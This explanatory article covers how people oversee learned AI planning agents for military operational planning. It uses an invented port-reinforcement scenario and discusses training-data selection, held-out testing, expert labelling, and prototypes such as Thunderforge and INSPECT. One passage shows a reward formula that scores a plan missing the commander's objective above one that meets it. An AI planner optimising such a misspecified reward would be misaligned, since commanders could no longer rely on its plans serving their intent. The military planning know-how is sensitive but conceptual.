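# Human oversight of learned planning agents in military operational planning

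## What learned planning agents do and where people can intervene

Operational planning is the staff work that turns a commander's objective into a plan for forces, time, space and supply across a campaign or major operation. Several armed forces are now testing software for parts of this work. A planning agent is a program that proposes, revises or compares courses of action (COAs), which are candidate ways to accomplish a mission, each detailed enough for a staff to compare with others. Developers wrote the rules for older planners by hand, but many newer agents learn their behaviour from examples, rewards or text. The experts who oversee a learned agent, people with planning or operational experience, usually cannot rewrite a faulty rule, because no such rule exists in readable form. Instead, they have to work on its training material, the tests it must pass and the plans it produces.

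### From objective to order

A small invented mission shows what a planning staff does. A joint commander, with ships, aircraft and ground troops from different services, must hold Varra, a port on a friendly island, before a hostile force can land there on day 12. The commander wants a brigade ashore by day 10 with its equipment and a month of supplies, 9,000 tonnes in all. Three cargo ships can carry 1,500 tonnes each, and each takes three days to cross in either direction. Transport aircraft can add 200 tonnes a day.

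The staff first analyses what the task requires, which forces are available and what the enemy can do. It then develops several COAs. In the first, everything goes by sea. The ships deliver on day 3 and again on day 9, and their six loads total exactly 9,000 tonnes, which leaves no margin for error. In the second, aircraft also fly in a light battalion during the first two days and then bring supplies, adding 2,000 tonnes by day 10. That is enough to cover the loss of a whole shipload. In the third, the ships avoid a narrow strait by sailing around the island. The longer crossing takes four days, so the second loads arrive only on day 12, and just 4,500 tonnes are ashore at the deadline. The staff drops this COA because it is not a viable plan, meaning one that the force could carry out with the available forces, fuel and time and within the rules.

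Officers then wargame each COA by playing it through against the enemy's likely moves. The enemy mines the strait after the ships' first crossing, and minesweepers need two days to clear it, so the second loads arrive on day 11. Both remaining COAs suffer this delay, but on day 10 the second has a battalion in the port and 6,500 tonnes ashore, compared with 4,500 tonnes for the first. The staff compares the two on criteria the commander has set, such as arrival time, fuel use and exposure to attack. The commander chooses the second COA even though the aircraft burn more fuel and the island's only airfield lies within missile range. The commander also sends the minesweepers ahead of the first convoy and issues an order that gives each subordinate unit its task.

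The US National Research Council's *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998) divides the US Army's version of this process into five stages: mission analysis, intelligence preparation of the battlefield, development of COAs, analysis of COAs, and decision and execution. Wargaming in that scheme is fairly shallow, a single sequence of action, reaction and counteraction like the one above. Doctrine also covers planning before an operation better than noticing that a plan is failing and replanning under pressure.

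Real staffs depart from the scheme. The National Research Council drew on a 1993 review by Fallesen, which covered hundreds of studies and reports on battlefield decision making. Staffs often skipped wargaming or did it superficially. When they produced three COAs, these were sometimes nicknamed "best", "look-alike" and "throw-away". Experienced planners tended to develop one workable idea and to look for another only if it failed, which Fallesen did not regard as necessarily bad. Records of human planning used to train an agent will therefore contain habits and shortcuts as well as doctrine.

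### Levels of war

Military writers distinguish three levels. The strategic level concerns national aims and the division of forces among regions, including whether to defend the island. The operational level concerns campaigns and major operations, and getting the brigade across the sea in time is a small example. At the tactical level, units fight particular engagements. For example, a platoon leader at Varra decides where to place machine guns along the quay. Each unit's tasks become the missions of the units below it.

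Planning differs by echelon. According to the National Research Council, planning at the lowest echelons focuses on routes and movement, takes minutes to hours, and relies heavily on experience of similar situations. From company to brigade, coordination and timing matter more. At division level and above, logistics becomes more important, operations may last days, and planning them may take weeks to months. Theatre plans can take much longer. Scale AI wrote in *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) that the seven-step process US joint staffs follow can take up to two years, though the company sells planning software and so has an interest in making the existing process look slow.

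### The parts of an agent

Researchers describe an agent with four terms. The state *s* is the situation as the agent receives it: at Varra, the day, the position of each ship, the tonnes ashore, the fuel left and the latest reports on the enemy. These reports may be wrong, so the state in the software can differ from the situation at sea. An action *a* is something the agent can do next, such as assigning a ship to a route. The policy is the learned rule that gives the next action for each situation, commonly written π(*a* | *s*), the probability of action *a* in state *s*. The reward *r* is a number that scores an outcome or a step. An agent that learns from rewards aims for a high total over the whole mission,

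*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

where the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Imitation learning is one of several ways developers can obtain a policy. They collect demonstrations, which are recorded examples of an expert planning or acting, and split them into pairs of a state and the action the expert took. Training raises the probability that the policy assigns to the expert's action. The method needs no reward, but it does need examples that resemble the situations the agent will meet.

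Reinforcement learning replaces the examples with trial and error, usually in simulation. The agent runs the Varra mission many thousands of times, and training shifts the policy towards actions that led to more reward. The policy it learns depends heavily on the reward function, the formula that scores each run. Suppose developers award one point for every 100 tonnes ashore by day 10 and subtract 20 for each ship lost. A plan that delivers the full 9,000 tonnes and loses one ship scores 70. A plan that delivers 7,500 tonnes and loses none scores 75, although it misses the commander's objective. Before training starts, somebody has to make a military judgement about how many points a ship is worth.

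The third kind of agent uses a large language model, a network trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. Its state is the text in its input, including the order, passages of doctrine and the results of earlier steps. Its actions are further text or calls to tools, such as a route calculator or a combat simulator. Developers can change its plans by changing the instructions and documents, without retraining the network. COA-GPT, a US Army research prototype, is an agent of this kind. An agent can also combine approaches, for example by using a language model to draft a plan and a simulator to do the calculations for ships and fuel.

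A hand-written planner would contain explicit rules, perhaps one that no cargo ship enters an unswept strait. An officer can read that rule, dispute it and have it changed. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) credits rule-based military systems with interpretability and reliability for this reason. It reports that critics fault end-to-end models, which learn to map raw inputs directly to outputs, for offering no comparable account of a decision. *Beyond Linear Planning* (Liikola and Blomvall, 2025) argues that early rule-based systems had a limited scope and could not learn from context, while newer agents can adapt to changing conditions and suggest options outside institutional habit. This is a conceptual argument by two officers, so it gives a reason to test learned planners but cannot show that the unfamiliar options would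 be any good.

### Where people intervene

Experts have their earliest influence when they choose the training examples. If every past plan in the training set involves crossing an undefended strait, an imitation learner cannot learn about mines from those plans, and adding contested crossings can fix that. Choosing examples cannot teach a judgement that none of the available planners ever showed. It also has little effect on an agent that learns only by trial and error. Experts can instead influence that agent by choosing which missions and enemies to put in the simulator.

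Labels add expert opinion to the training data. An expert may mark a plan as unworkable or record which of two plans is better, which is called a preference label. An agent can learn from preference labels that the air-and-sea plan for Varra is better than the sea-only plan, but not that either plan is viable, because both could be bad. A label doesn't change the agent until a training step uses it.

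Experts' time is scarce, so someone must also decide which cases they examine and how much weight each case carries in training. These priorities direct improvement towards the situations that matter most, such as rare ones where errors would do serious harm, but they create no new knowledge. A team that spends all its hours on the mined strait will know little about how the agent behaves when missiles close the airfield.

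The way developers built the agent matters most when an expert has to correct its mistakes. Suppose an officer objects to a plan that sends cargo ships ahead of the minesweepers. For an imitation learner, the correction becomes another demonstration. For a reinforcement learner, the officer's revised plan may have no effect, and the developers may have to change the reward or the simulated minefield. For a language model, adding a sentence to the instructions may be enough, but only while that sentence remains in the text the model receives, and the model may still fail to follow it. The officer cannot assume that any of these changes will affect only the use of minesweepers, as a change to one isolated written rule might.

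After testing an agent before use, commanders can refuse it, restrict it to certain missions, or send it back for more training, but the tests themselves do not change the agent. A test supports conclusions about cases like those it contained. Scale AI concedes that standard metrics for AI reliability "remain immature". It also warns that a convincing written rationale can mask an error, so assurance should rest on behaviour that people can test.

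Review of live plans comes last, and it is the only point at which an expert sees the actual mission. A reviewer can reject a plan, amend it or ask for another, but the agent will make the same mistake again unless somebody carries the edit back into its training data, reward or instructions. The reviewer also works from the options on the screen. If the agent never generated the air-and-sea plan for Varra, approving the best of the others will not reveal it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, weakens review further, especially when time is short. Commanders remain fully responsible despite these limits. Major General John Cogbill of the US Army's 11th Airborne Division said in DVIDS's *LANPAC 2026 Panel Emphasizes the Importance of Decision Superiority* (2026) that AI "cannot replace the command responsibility".

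### Prototypes and tools in use, 2025 and 2026

Thunderforge is the clearest public example of an agent project aimed at the operational level. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced it in March 2025 and gave the prototype contract to Scale AI, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners. Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia* (2025) noted that the value was undisclosed. The first users were to be the US Indo-Pacific Command and the US European Command. (American commentators on ChinaTalk's *WarTalk* mention that the former went back to the name Pacific Command in 2026, hence the "PACOM" of recent sources.)

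DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* reports that the military wanted software that could summarise large volumes of information, draft operations plans and orders, wargame courses of action automatically and compare their advantages and risks. DIU expected the first deployments to support campaign development, the allocation of resources across a theatre and strategic assessment. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* describes the likely drafts as documents for staff officers to review, and quotes Scale AI's promise that the tools would be "always under human oversight". Officers would therefore intervene mainly at the last of the points above. This description does not specify who selects the examples or what happens to an officer's edits.

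Scale AI describes a three-layer design in which planners type requests in ordinary language, agents translate these into calls to simulators and collect the answers, and the simulators run the models. One of the first simulators is SAFE-SiM, from the Pentagon research agency DARPA. It models missions from the seafloor to space faster than real time. At present, specialist analysts have to set up such models, runs can take days, and staffs in a crisis often abandon modelling first. With agents making the calls, a planner at Varra could ask what happens if the enemy mines the strait on day 4, and then on day 2, without waiting for an analyst. Scale AI also says that agents can adjust the variables and start further runs on their own. If so, the planner would need to know which assumptions the agents had changed, and faster runs would not correct errors in the simulated minefield.

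It is harder to establish how much of this works. In May 2025 Bob Stephenson, an Indo-Pacific Command official, told Defense One (*INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*) that the command was already using a language model to assess COAs and was about to bring Thunderforge into the second half of Pacific Sentry, an exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. He spoke beforehand and gave no results. The contract announcement quoted by MeriTalk had described agents that simulate wargames and refine COAs. Ten months after that announcement, Tadross and Jonker (2026), writing for Scale AI in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, said that agents "will be designed to" run thousands of simulations overnight, which is a statement of intent. In a white paper the same month, the company reported that testing was under way at both commands and called plans that update themselves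 from live sensor data "not yet a capability".

By autumn 2026, the company's tone was more confident. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page, advertises "real-world results" from both commands. The page is marketing, and as of November 2026 there appears to be no public government statement that Thunderforge has moved from prototype to regular service. That move is not automatic. Beck, DIU's director, told the House Armed Services Committee in 2025 that the unit had awarded 81 prototype contracts in fiscal year 2024 and moved 13 commercial products into wider military use, and that its cumulative transition rate was 56 percent. The Pentagon's Agent Network, a 2026 project on agents for work ranging from campaign planning to strikes, is also a development effort.

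Tools in daily use tend to do narrower jobs. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that during the 2026 war with Iran, technical specialists built software beside the staff of US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for the other commands. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026) summarises an interview with the official who ran the work, who said that about 33 apps were built in two weeks and roughly half were still in use. One condensed State Department cables about access and overflight, and another summarised the previous day's aircraft and cargo movements in about 15 seconds. The official's figures have not been independently confirmed. These apps supply facts to planners, and the account, which omits some classified details, does not describe any of them proposing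 a campaign plan.

The Army is extending Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a set of connected hardware and software for headquarters, to more units. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* that I Corps would be the first of these additional units to receive it. A corps plans at the operational level, but buying the system that carries its data is not the same as fielding an agent that writes its plans. Mitchell (2026) observed in *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today* that early results across the services had in some cases fallen short of the hype.

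The language model inside a planning tool may change while the tool is in service. Park and colleagues cite reports that Anthropic's language model Claude was used inside the Maven Smart System, the US military's intelligence analysis platform. In September 2026, Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department was close to replacing the company's models in all classified work. A staff's tests of an agent on one language model do not cover the same agent on the successor, even if the screens and instructions look the same.

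### Why tactical results may not carry over

Most measured results on learned planning agents come from tactical experiments or from battle management, which means directing aircraft and weapons during a fight. COA-GPT planned a small simulated battle, and in the US Air Force's DASH trials, software offered options to air battle managers. Park and colleagues find that secrecy and commercial restrictions still limit published evaluations of complete planning systems.

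Some skills may transfer from tactical trials to planning at higher echelons. The National Research Council panel believed that the basic activities of planning are similar across services and echelons, and an agent that can extract constraints from an order for a company may well do the same with an order for a corps. But the panel was describing how people plan, and it also found that logistics and long-term coordination matter more at higher levels. A tactical trial may include no supply problem, whereas at Varra the viability of a plan depends on the tonnage.

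Longer operations are also harder to train for, partly because the formula for total reward gives later results less weight. With a discount of γ = 0.99 per decision, a result 30 decisions away keeps about 74 percent of its weight in training, and one 300 decisions away keeps about 5 percent. Developers can raise γ, but then the agent has to learn which of several hundred earlier choices led to the result, and that usually takes many more trials. Each trial of a campaign is also slower to simulate than a skirmish, and depends on more assumptions about what the enemy, allies and governments would do over several weeks. Real campaigns are too few and too different from one another for developers to check those assumptions the way they can check a model of a platoon attack against repeated exercises.

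## Selecting the planning examples an agent learns from

An imitation learner reproduces the choices in its training set, and a language model given past plans as patterns to follow depends on those plans in a similar way. Developers therefore need records of good planning, but few exist in a suitable form because staffs keep records for other purposes. A staff writes an order for its units to act on, and an exercise team logs events to run the debriefing.

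### What planning records contain

Past plans and orders are the most direct evidence of how staffs plan at the operational level. The order for Varra would give each unit's tasks, the sailing dates, the flights and the supplies. It would probably not mention the route around the island, which the staff dropped. The order therefore gives a learner an example of ships using the strait but no information about when another route would be better. Some staffs also keep the briefing in which they compared COAs, but the rejected options may include the "throw-away" kind that Fallesen described. Outcomes are often missing too, because most contingency plans never go into effect and commanders change the ones that do as events unfold, often by spoken order.

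Exercise logs can show where each unit was, when messages went out and how a plan changed over several days, but they are weaker on spoken coordination. Craven, Oden and colleagues (2019), in *Man-Machine Interoperation in Training for Large Force Exercise Air Missions*, built software to score a tactical task, simulated air missions with 18 friendly aircraft. During the project they found that the software also needed the pilots' "contracts", agreed calls such as the one for leaving the target area. Pilots can misinterpret or forget a call, and a flight track alone cannot show which happened. Logs also depend on staff using the software that produces them. In an exercise described in *War on the Rocks*, many staff had not trained on the new data tools, and one officer said he had no time to learn them "while we're trying to execute".

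Wargame records show more of the reasoning behind a plan because they include each move, the opponent's response and the umpire's ruling. But the ruling is a judgement, so a recorded win means only that the umpire thought the plan would work. Organisers seldom repeat a game, which makes it hard to tell whether a plan won on merit or by luck. The quick wargames that staffs run during their own planning may leave only notes.

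Simulation runs have the fewest gaps in their records. The software can store every position, shot and tonne of fuel for both sides, and developers can repeat a mission a thousand times with small changes. But the outcomes are only as good as the simulation model, and the records can still lack data an assessor needs. Craven and colleagues could not derive accurate measures of surface-to-air threats from their simulator's data, so they reported no result for their preferred scoring method on the objective of suppressing enemy air defences.

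Doctrine is the easiest source to obtain because the US armed forces publish much of it. It sets out procedures and principles but contains few cases that link a situation to a decision and a result, so an imitation learner cannot train on it directly. A language model can take doctrine as input, but it may produce a plan that follows the prescribed format and still assigns too few ships to an objective.

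### Access and record-keeping

The fullest records of operational planning are usually secret. Developers can ask for redacted copies, but the missing details, such as ranges, timings and stock levels, may be what made a plan viable. Experts without the right clearance cannot check the originals. Although large air exercises take place regularly, Craven and colleagues, a team from Lockheed Martin and MIT, knew of no mission data they had permission to use, so they had to create their own.

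Military networks add a further barrier. Military Times' *Army debuts data operations center to serve as information hub* (2026) reports that Army datasets often sit on separate systems and require different clearances. The Army opened a data operations centre in April 2026, as a six-month pilot, to connect them. The U.S. Army's *Army launches data operations center to give warfighters the decisive edge* quotes Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's networks, as telling reporters, "We don't have a data problem. We have a data management problem." That may be right for vehicle positions and ammunition stocks, but planning examples are harder because a data centre cannot recover reasons that nobody wrote down. *Towards Incorporating AI into the Mission Planning Process* (Kane, Moody and Harradon, 2021), a study concerned with the US Navy, notes that many mission planning environments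 have limited data or do not capture the right data.

Some records that do reach developers are wrong in ways that are hard to spot. The U.S. Army's *Dirty Data* examines how soldiers log working hours in a logistics system. Soldiers gain very little from entering their hours, and many entries are close to zero. A few very high entries offset these, so the totals look usable but are not. Staff officers who fill in a planning database for a future agent would have a similarly weak incentive. RAND's *Developing a Concept of Operations for Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2021) describes the remedy as "grunt work" in which people tag the data, store and move it securely, and make it easy to reach before machine learning can use it.

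### Matching examples to missions

Selection should start from a specific description of the missions the agent will plan, such as "moving up to a brigade by sea and air to a friendly port under threat of attack". This description would include Varra and exclude a river crossing, while "joint operations" is too vague to select by. Experts then list the conditions that would change a plan and count the archive's examples of each combination.

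A hypothetical agent plans a division's land operations. Its experts choose four kinds of terrain, five enemy postures (such as attacking or withdrawing), three force ratios and two limits on planning time, which makes 4 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 120 combinations. The archive holds 300 exercises, an average of 2.5 per combination. But 240 of them fall into only 20 combinations, because the division rehearses the same few war plans every year. The other 60 exercises can cover at most 60 of the remaining 100 combinations, so at least 40 combinations have none.

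A single test score can hide this. Suppose the agent produces a viable plan in 95 percent of cases from the 20 common combinations and in 40 percent of cases from the other 100. It would score 84 percent on test cases drawn at random from the archive, where four-fifths of cases come from the common combinations. It would score 49 percent if real missions were spread evenly across all 120 combinations.

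The count should be of separate exercises rather than state-action pairs, because one exercise can yield thousands of pairs that all share the same ground and enemy. Adding control of the air as a condition, with three possible values, would raise the total to 360 combinations and leave even more of them without examples, but omitting it would treat an advance under friendly aircraft the same as one under enemy bombing. Experts can reduce the total by removing combinations that cannot occur.

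The division would need at least 440 new examples, more than its whole archive, to bring each of the 100 thin combinations up to five. Exercises will not supply that many. Experts can plan some of the missing missions on paper, which is quicker but gives no outcome, and simulation can supply others. Giving rare examples more weight in training does not help with combinations that have no examples. The commander can bar the agent from missions where a gap remains.

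Each example also needs a provenance record showing who made the plan, when, with which forces and under which doctrine, and whether anyone carried it out. The record should note whether software drafted part of the plan, since otherwise a new agent may learn an older agent's mistakes as expert practice.

The date of a planning example matters because examples become outdated. *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* (Walsh, Menthe and colleagues, 2021), a RAND study for the US Air Force, sets out ten characteristics of command problems that affect which AI methods suit them. They include data availability and the rate of environment change, meaning how long it takes for conditions to change so much that past tactics and learning are outdated. In the study's illustration, knowledge of the environment stays valid for at least two weeks but probably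 not for more than a month. At that pace, a ten-year archive would be a poor guide to the enemy's current tactics, although the depth of the harbour at Varra would be the same. Walsh and colleagues also compared an optimisation program with a simple heuristic in a case study of air attack planning. Neither method has to learn from past plans, so a shortage of examples can be a reason to choose a planner of this kind instead of a learned one.

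Before training starts, developers set some scenarios aside for testing. They need to set aside every run and variant of each scenario, as the air-mission experiment described later shows.

### Learning ship defence from winning games

Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling*, trained a program to copy people defending a ship. The task is tactical, but the study is unusually clear about which examples it used. In a training game called Strike Group Defender, players faced ten types of threat and could launch five types of decoy to draw missiles away from their ship. A player gained 10,000 points for each missile neutralised, lost 5,000 for each hit and lost between 25 and 1,000 for each decoy launched, with small adjustments for the time missiles spent homing in on a decoy or the ship.

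The researchers collected 311 games by 35 players across 45 threat configurations. Some players had professional experience or training in missile defence, and others had only general knowledge of it. In 16 of the configurations, at least one player protected the ship from every missile. Those 16 configurations accounted for 162 games by 27 players. The researchers then took one winning game from each of these configurations, so only 16 of the 311 games served as examples.

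Their method, apprenticeship scheduling, turns each decision into comparisons. Suppose a player could launch a flare to the north, a flare to the south or a drone, and chooses the drone. The program pairs the drone with each flare, subtracts the features of the rejected action from those of the chosen one, and adds features of the overall situation. It labels the result 1. It then reverses the subtraction and labels that result 0, so one choice among three actions yields four training examples. From these, a decision tree (a series of simple tests on the features) learns a function *f*(*i*, *j*) that predicts whether an expert would prefer action *i* to action *j*. In a new situation the program picks the action with the highest total against all the alternatives,

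*i*\* = argmaxᵢ Σⱼ *f*(*i*, *j*)

and a second classifier decides whether to act on it now or wait.

The method can learn without practising in a simulator, but it needs a list of what the player could have done instead. A game supplies that list, but an archived campaign order does not, because the staff's rejected options are missing and nobody can list every alternative. The method also relies on experts to name the features that matter. When the researchers applied it to a hospital ward, they did not learn until later, from the nurses, that only one room had cardiac monitoring equipment. The program therefore sometimes recommended a less suitable room for a patient with heart problems.

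For the ship game, the program was trained on 15 winning games and tested on the configuration left out, and this was repeated for all 16 configurations. The program averaged 87,540 points (standard deviation 16,842), and the players averaged 74,728 (standard deviation 26,824). The program beat the players' mean score in 12 configurations and fell short in four. The paper gives this a significance level of *p* < 0.011, but the chance of 12 or more wins out of 16 between equal opponents is about 0.038, which is weaker evidence but still within the paper's threshold of 0.05.

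The comparison also favours the program, which learned only from wins, whereas the players' average appears to include their losing games. Copying a few well-chosen games was enough to beat the average player, but the comparison does not show whether the program would beat the people who won those games.

### Whether to keep the failures

Selecting only successful games worked in this case, but it left out 29 of the 45 configurations, apparently because no player had stopped every missile in them. These configurations were probably harder. An operational archive filtered the same way would lose many contested crossings and keep the easy ones. The filter also discards good decisions from imperfect games. A player who diverted nine of ten missiles would score about 85,000 before the smaller adjustments, well above the players' average, but the game would not count as a success.

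Another problem is that bad plans sometimes succeed by luck. Imagine an archive of 100 convoys through mined straits. In 50 cases the staff had the mines swept first, and 40 of those convoys got through. In the other 50 they did not, and 15 got through. Keeping only the successes leaves 55 examples, of which 15, or 27 percent, are unswept crossings. An imitation learner trained on them would send ships through unswept straits in about a quarter of similar cases. Adding the failures without marking them makes this worse, because the learner would then copy the unswept crossing half the time. The archive is most useful when each example is labeled with its outcome, because the labels show that 80 percent of convoys got through with sweeping and 30 percent without.

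Failures belong in the archive, but they should be used only with a training method that can treat them as failures. Craven and colleagues needed failed missions because their software had to judge missions. With an experienced mission commander, they designed 12 variants of one air mission. In some, the escort lost more than half its aircraft, the strike hit the wrong target or the force shot down a non-military aircraft. An evaluator trained on such cases can help screen a planning agent's drafts. Experts can also mark where a failed plan went wrong and keep the sound decisions before that point. Gombolay and colleagues do not report training a version on the losing games as well, so their study does not show how much those games would have helped.

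The researchers also tested faulty examples on artificial scheduling problems, each with 20 tasks and two workers. After training on five perfect schedules, the program averaged at least 90 percent accuracy both in choosing tasks and in recognising when to schedule nothing. It reached the same level with 15 schedules in which the simulated expert made a wrong choice 20 percent of the time. But these wrong choices were random, so they formed no pattern to copy, whereas real planners share habits. If most plans in an archive send cargo ships out at night because of a threat that no longer exists, an imitation learner will copy the sailing time.

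The air-mission software learned a pattern of this kind. One of its methods took missions that the commander had marked as successful or failed and inferred rules about what must always hold, what must eventually happen and in which order. For the objective of destroying the assigned target on time, the inferred rules required the force to shoot down every enemy aircraft before the time window closed. Craven and colleagues judged this unnecessary. They could have deleted the rule because the method states its rules openly. Such a rule would have been harder to find in a neural network trained on the same missions.

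### Held-out scenarios and simulated data

A test overstates an agent's ability if its cases resemble the training examples too closely. The easiest mistake is to shuffle all the recorded decisions and set aside a random fifth for testing. The test set then contains the Varra staff's decision on day 4, while the training set contains its decisions on days 3 and 5. Setting aside one whole run at a time is better but may not be enough. Craven and colleagues ran nearly all of their 12 variants twice, for a total of 24 missions, and tested their neural networks by leaving out one mission at a time. The second run of the same variant usually stayed in the training set. The networks labelled the phases of a mission with 90 to 92 percent accuracy, but they may therefore be less accurate on a new kind of mission.

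The same experiment shows how much the choice of test data can matter. The rule-inferring method was 92 to 96 percent accurate on three mission objectives when the researchers tested it on the missions it had learned from. When they held out groups of missions for testing, its accuracy fell to 67 percent for air superiority, 71 percent for destroying the target and 88 percent for limiting friendly losses. The neural networks scored 67, 67 and 63 percent on these objectives by always predicting the most common outcome. On new missions, the method was clearly better than a constant guess only for limiting friendly losses.

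A new test scenario may differ from the training examples in only one respect. Gombolay and colleagues also used their program, trained on a level with ten missiles, to give an optimiser a starting solution. In levels with 20 missiles, the optimiser found the best solution 9.5 times faster on average with the program's starting solution than alone. However, the missiles came from directions sampled from the original level, so the test supports a claim about larger attacks but not about attacks from unfamiliar directions. Keeping test scenarios separate from training data is even harder for an agent built on a language model, because the model's original training text may include published accounts of a historical campaign. Scenarios that experts write for the test and keep private are safer.

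When the examples are simulated, held-out scenarios can share the training set's errors. If minesweepers in the simulator always clear the strait at Varra in two days, an agent trained on ten thousand runs will learn to schedule the convoy for the third day. It will then pass every held-out test in that simulator, even if real minesweepers often need five days.

Scripted behaviour causes similar problems. In one variant, the escort suffers heavy losses and the mission commander aborts. To produce it, the design used by Craven and colleagues let the operator pause the simulation, order every aircraft home and resume. A planner trained on that run would learn from the operator's intervention. The team had also trained an earlier model on missions that human pilots flew in a simulator, but could not use it on aircraft that the simulation engine controlled. Developers who train on simulated plans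 therefore need some test cases from outside that simulator, such as exercise records or a second simulator with different assumptions. Experts can also question the simulator's inputs, for example by asking a minesweeping officer how long the strait would really take to clear.

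## Labelling plans and recording expert judgement

An archived plan shows what a staff decided, but seldom whether other experts would have agreed. Experts can record that judgement by labelling plans, including plans that no staff wrote, such as an agent's drafts.

Suppose an agent drafts two plans for Varra. In draft A, three cargo ships load 3,000 tonnes of vehicles and 2,000 tonnes of supplies on day 0 and enter the strait immediately, with the minesweepers a day behind them. The ships can carry only 4,500 tonnes in total, and nobody has checked the strait for mines. In draft B, the ships load 4,500 tonnes and wait two days while the minesweepers check the strait. Both drafts also use aircraft. An expert could attach any of seven kinds of label to draft A.

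| Label | On draft A | Expert's effort | Likely agreement | What a learner can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right next action | Send the minesweepers first | Small, once the expert knows the situation | Moderate, since several moves may be sound | An imitation learner can copy it directly |
| Intent behind a move | Sweep the strait so that both sets of loads get through | Small | Low in free text, higher with a fixed list of purposes | A goal that other actions could also serve |
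| Violated constraint | 5,000 tonnes on ships that hold 4,500 | Small for arithmetic, larger for rules of engagement | High where the rule is explicit | Training data for a program that screens drafts |
| Rating | Safety: 2 out of 5 | Small | Often low, since officers use scales differently | A score to predict |
| Preference | B is better than A | Moderate, with two plans to read | High for clear gaps, low for close ones | Comparisons from which training can derive a reward |
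| Written critique | A paragraph on mines, loading and timing | Large | Hard to measure | Text for a language model; other learners need it in coded form |
| Reusable rule | Flag any plan that sends cargo ships into an unswept strait | Largest | High on simple cases, lower on exceptions | A check that runs on every later plan |

No published trial appears to have compared all seven on the same military plans, so the entries on effort and agreement are estimates.

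A learner can infer from a rating of 2 that draft A is poor, but not which part of it is at fault. The preference for draft B is also ambiguous, because draft B corrects both the loading and the order of sailing, and the learner cannot tell which change the officer cared about. Developers can prepare pairs of plans that differ in only one respect, but they then need more comparisons. The constraint label identifies the loading error exactly but is no help with the mines. Recording the intent is most useful when circumstances change. If no minesweepers are available, an agent cannot follow the advice "send the minesweepers first", but if it has learned the purpose, it can look for another way to get the loads through.

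Labelling an existing draft usually takes far less time than producing a new demonstration. An estimate made for CADET, an Army planning program, is that a single planning product takes about 16 person-hours. But an officer who rates a campaign plan after reading it for two minutes has probably rated only the summary, not the full plan.

A team will want several types of feedback at once. *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (Madison, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), a US Army research agenda, lists demonstrations, corrections, ratings and comparisons among the ways people can guide a learner. It describes both combining these in one learning system and inferring what people intend in long planning tasks as open problems.

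### Rules that planners wrote themselves

Experts were recording reusable rules about plans well before today's learned agents. In the 1990s, Air Force planners from the Pentagon's Checkmate group worked with researchers at the University of Southern California on INSPECT, a program that checks the air portion of a campaign plan. In *INSPECT*, Valente, Gil and Swartout describe the program as a central component of several major DARPA demonstrations. Engineers coded its knowledge by hand, so it did not learn in the modern sense, but its history shows what it takes to put planners' judgement into a form software can use.

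A planner entered the campaign's objectives and ran INSPECT, which listed the problems it found. Some problems were structural, such as an objective that served no higher objective, or two objectives with contradictory timings. Others concerned resources, such as a mission with no suitable aircraft available. INSPECT marked each problem as a warning, a caution or a note, terms familiar to pilots, and gave an explanation and a possible fix. The planners had asked for suggestions because they did not want the tool to lock them into an answer.

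Valente, Blythe and colleagues, in *On the Role of Humans in Enterprise Control Systems* (1999), report that INSPECT found unintentional errors in every plan their experts produced. They do not say how many errors it found, and they were assessing their own tool. Some of the checks also enforced a particular planning method, in which every task must trace back to a higher objective, so a sound plan written by another method could fail them.

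The most lasting result may have been a vocabulary for stating objectives. Planners had been typing objectives as free text, which INSPECT could not interpret. The team found that fewer than 30 verbs covered the objectives, and that each verb took a limited set of objects, places and times. They built an editor that offered valid completions and still allowed free text. While agreeing on the vocabulary, the planners banned "conduct operations" as an objective because it describes everything in an air campaign. A fixed vocabulary makes intent labels easier to compare, since two officers with the same intent are more likely to use the same words.

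INSPECT's users could make simple changes, but adding a new kind of check usually took a knowledge engineer, a specialist who turns experts' statements into formal code. The same group built PSMTool so that planners could add such checks themselves, using a general catalogue of plan faults. *A Problem-Solving Method for Plan Evaluation and Critiquing*, by Blythe and Gil, illustrates the catalogue with a check on shipping. The catalogue already contains the step that compares the amount of a resource needed with the amount available. An expert adds only that a cargo needs capacity equal to its weight, and that the capacity available is the sum of the loads of the ships in port.

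That check would find nothing wrong with draft A, because the 3,000 tonnes of vehicles and the 2,000 tonnes of supplies each fit within 4,500 tonnes. Blythe and Gil therefore add a second rule that cargoes leaving the same port on the same day share the same ships. The check then compares the combined 5,000 tonnes with 4,500 and flags the plan. An expert may well leave out the second rule because people find it too obvious to mention.

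With PSMTool, a user answered a few questions to classify the new check, filled in the missing calculations in an English-like editor and ran the result on an existing plan. The developers tested it at Fort Leavenworth on tactical Army COAs. Four officers had one day's training. Their computer experience ranged from reading email to some exposure to Java. Each then tried to add four checks, two with PSMTool and two without, and two of the officers used the tool first. Valente and colleagues report that the officers added more checks with the tool, worked faster and made fewer errors, but they give no figures. A fifth officer, with no programming experience and about 45 minutes of instruction, added two checks in a time comparable to the others'. The trial shows that planners could add checks without a knowledge engineer helping them, but it involved only five people and no times were published,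 so it cannot show how much labour the tool saved.

A later DARPA project tested rule-writing over a longer period. Barker, Blythe and colleagues (2003), in *A Knowledge Acquisition Tool for Course of Action Analysis*, gave two retired officers a system called SHAKEN, in which users draw rules as diagrams. After seven days of training and eight of work, the officers had entered three courses of action for ground attacks at division level and below, and 60 pieces of knowledge for critiquing such plans. One piece recorded that an aviation unit attacking armour needs only half the defender's combat power, although an attacker normally wants three times the defender's.

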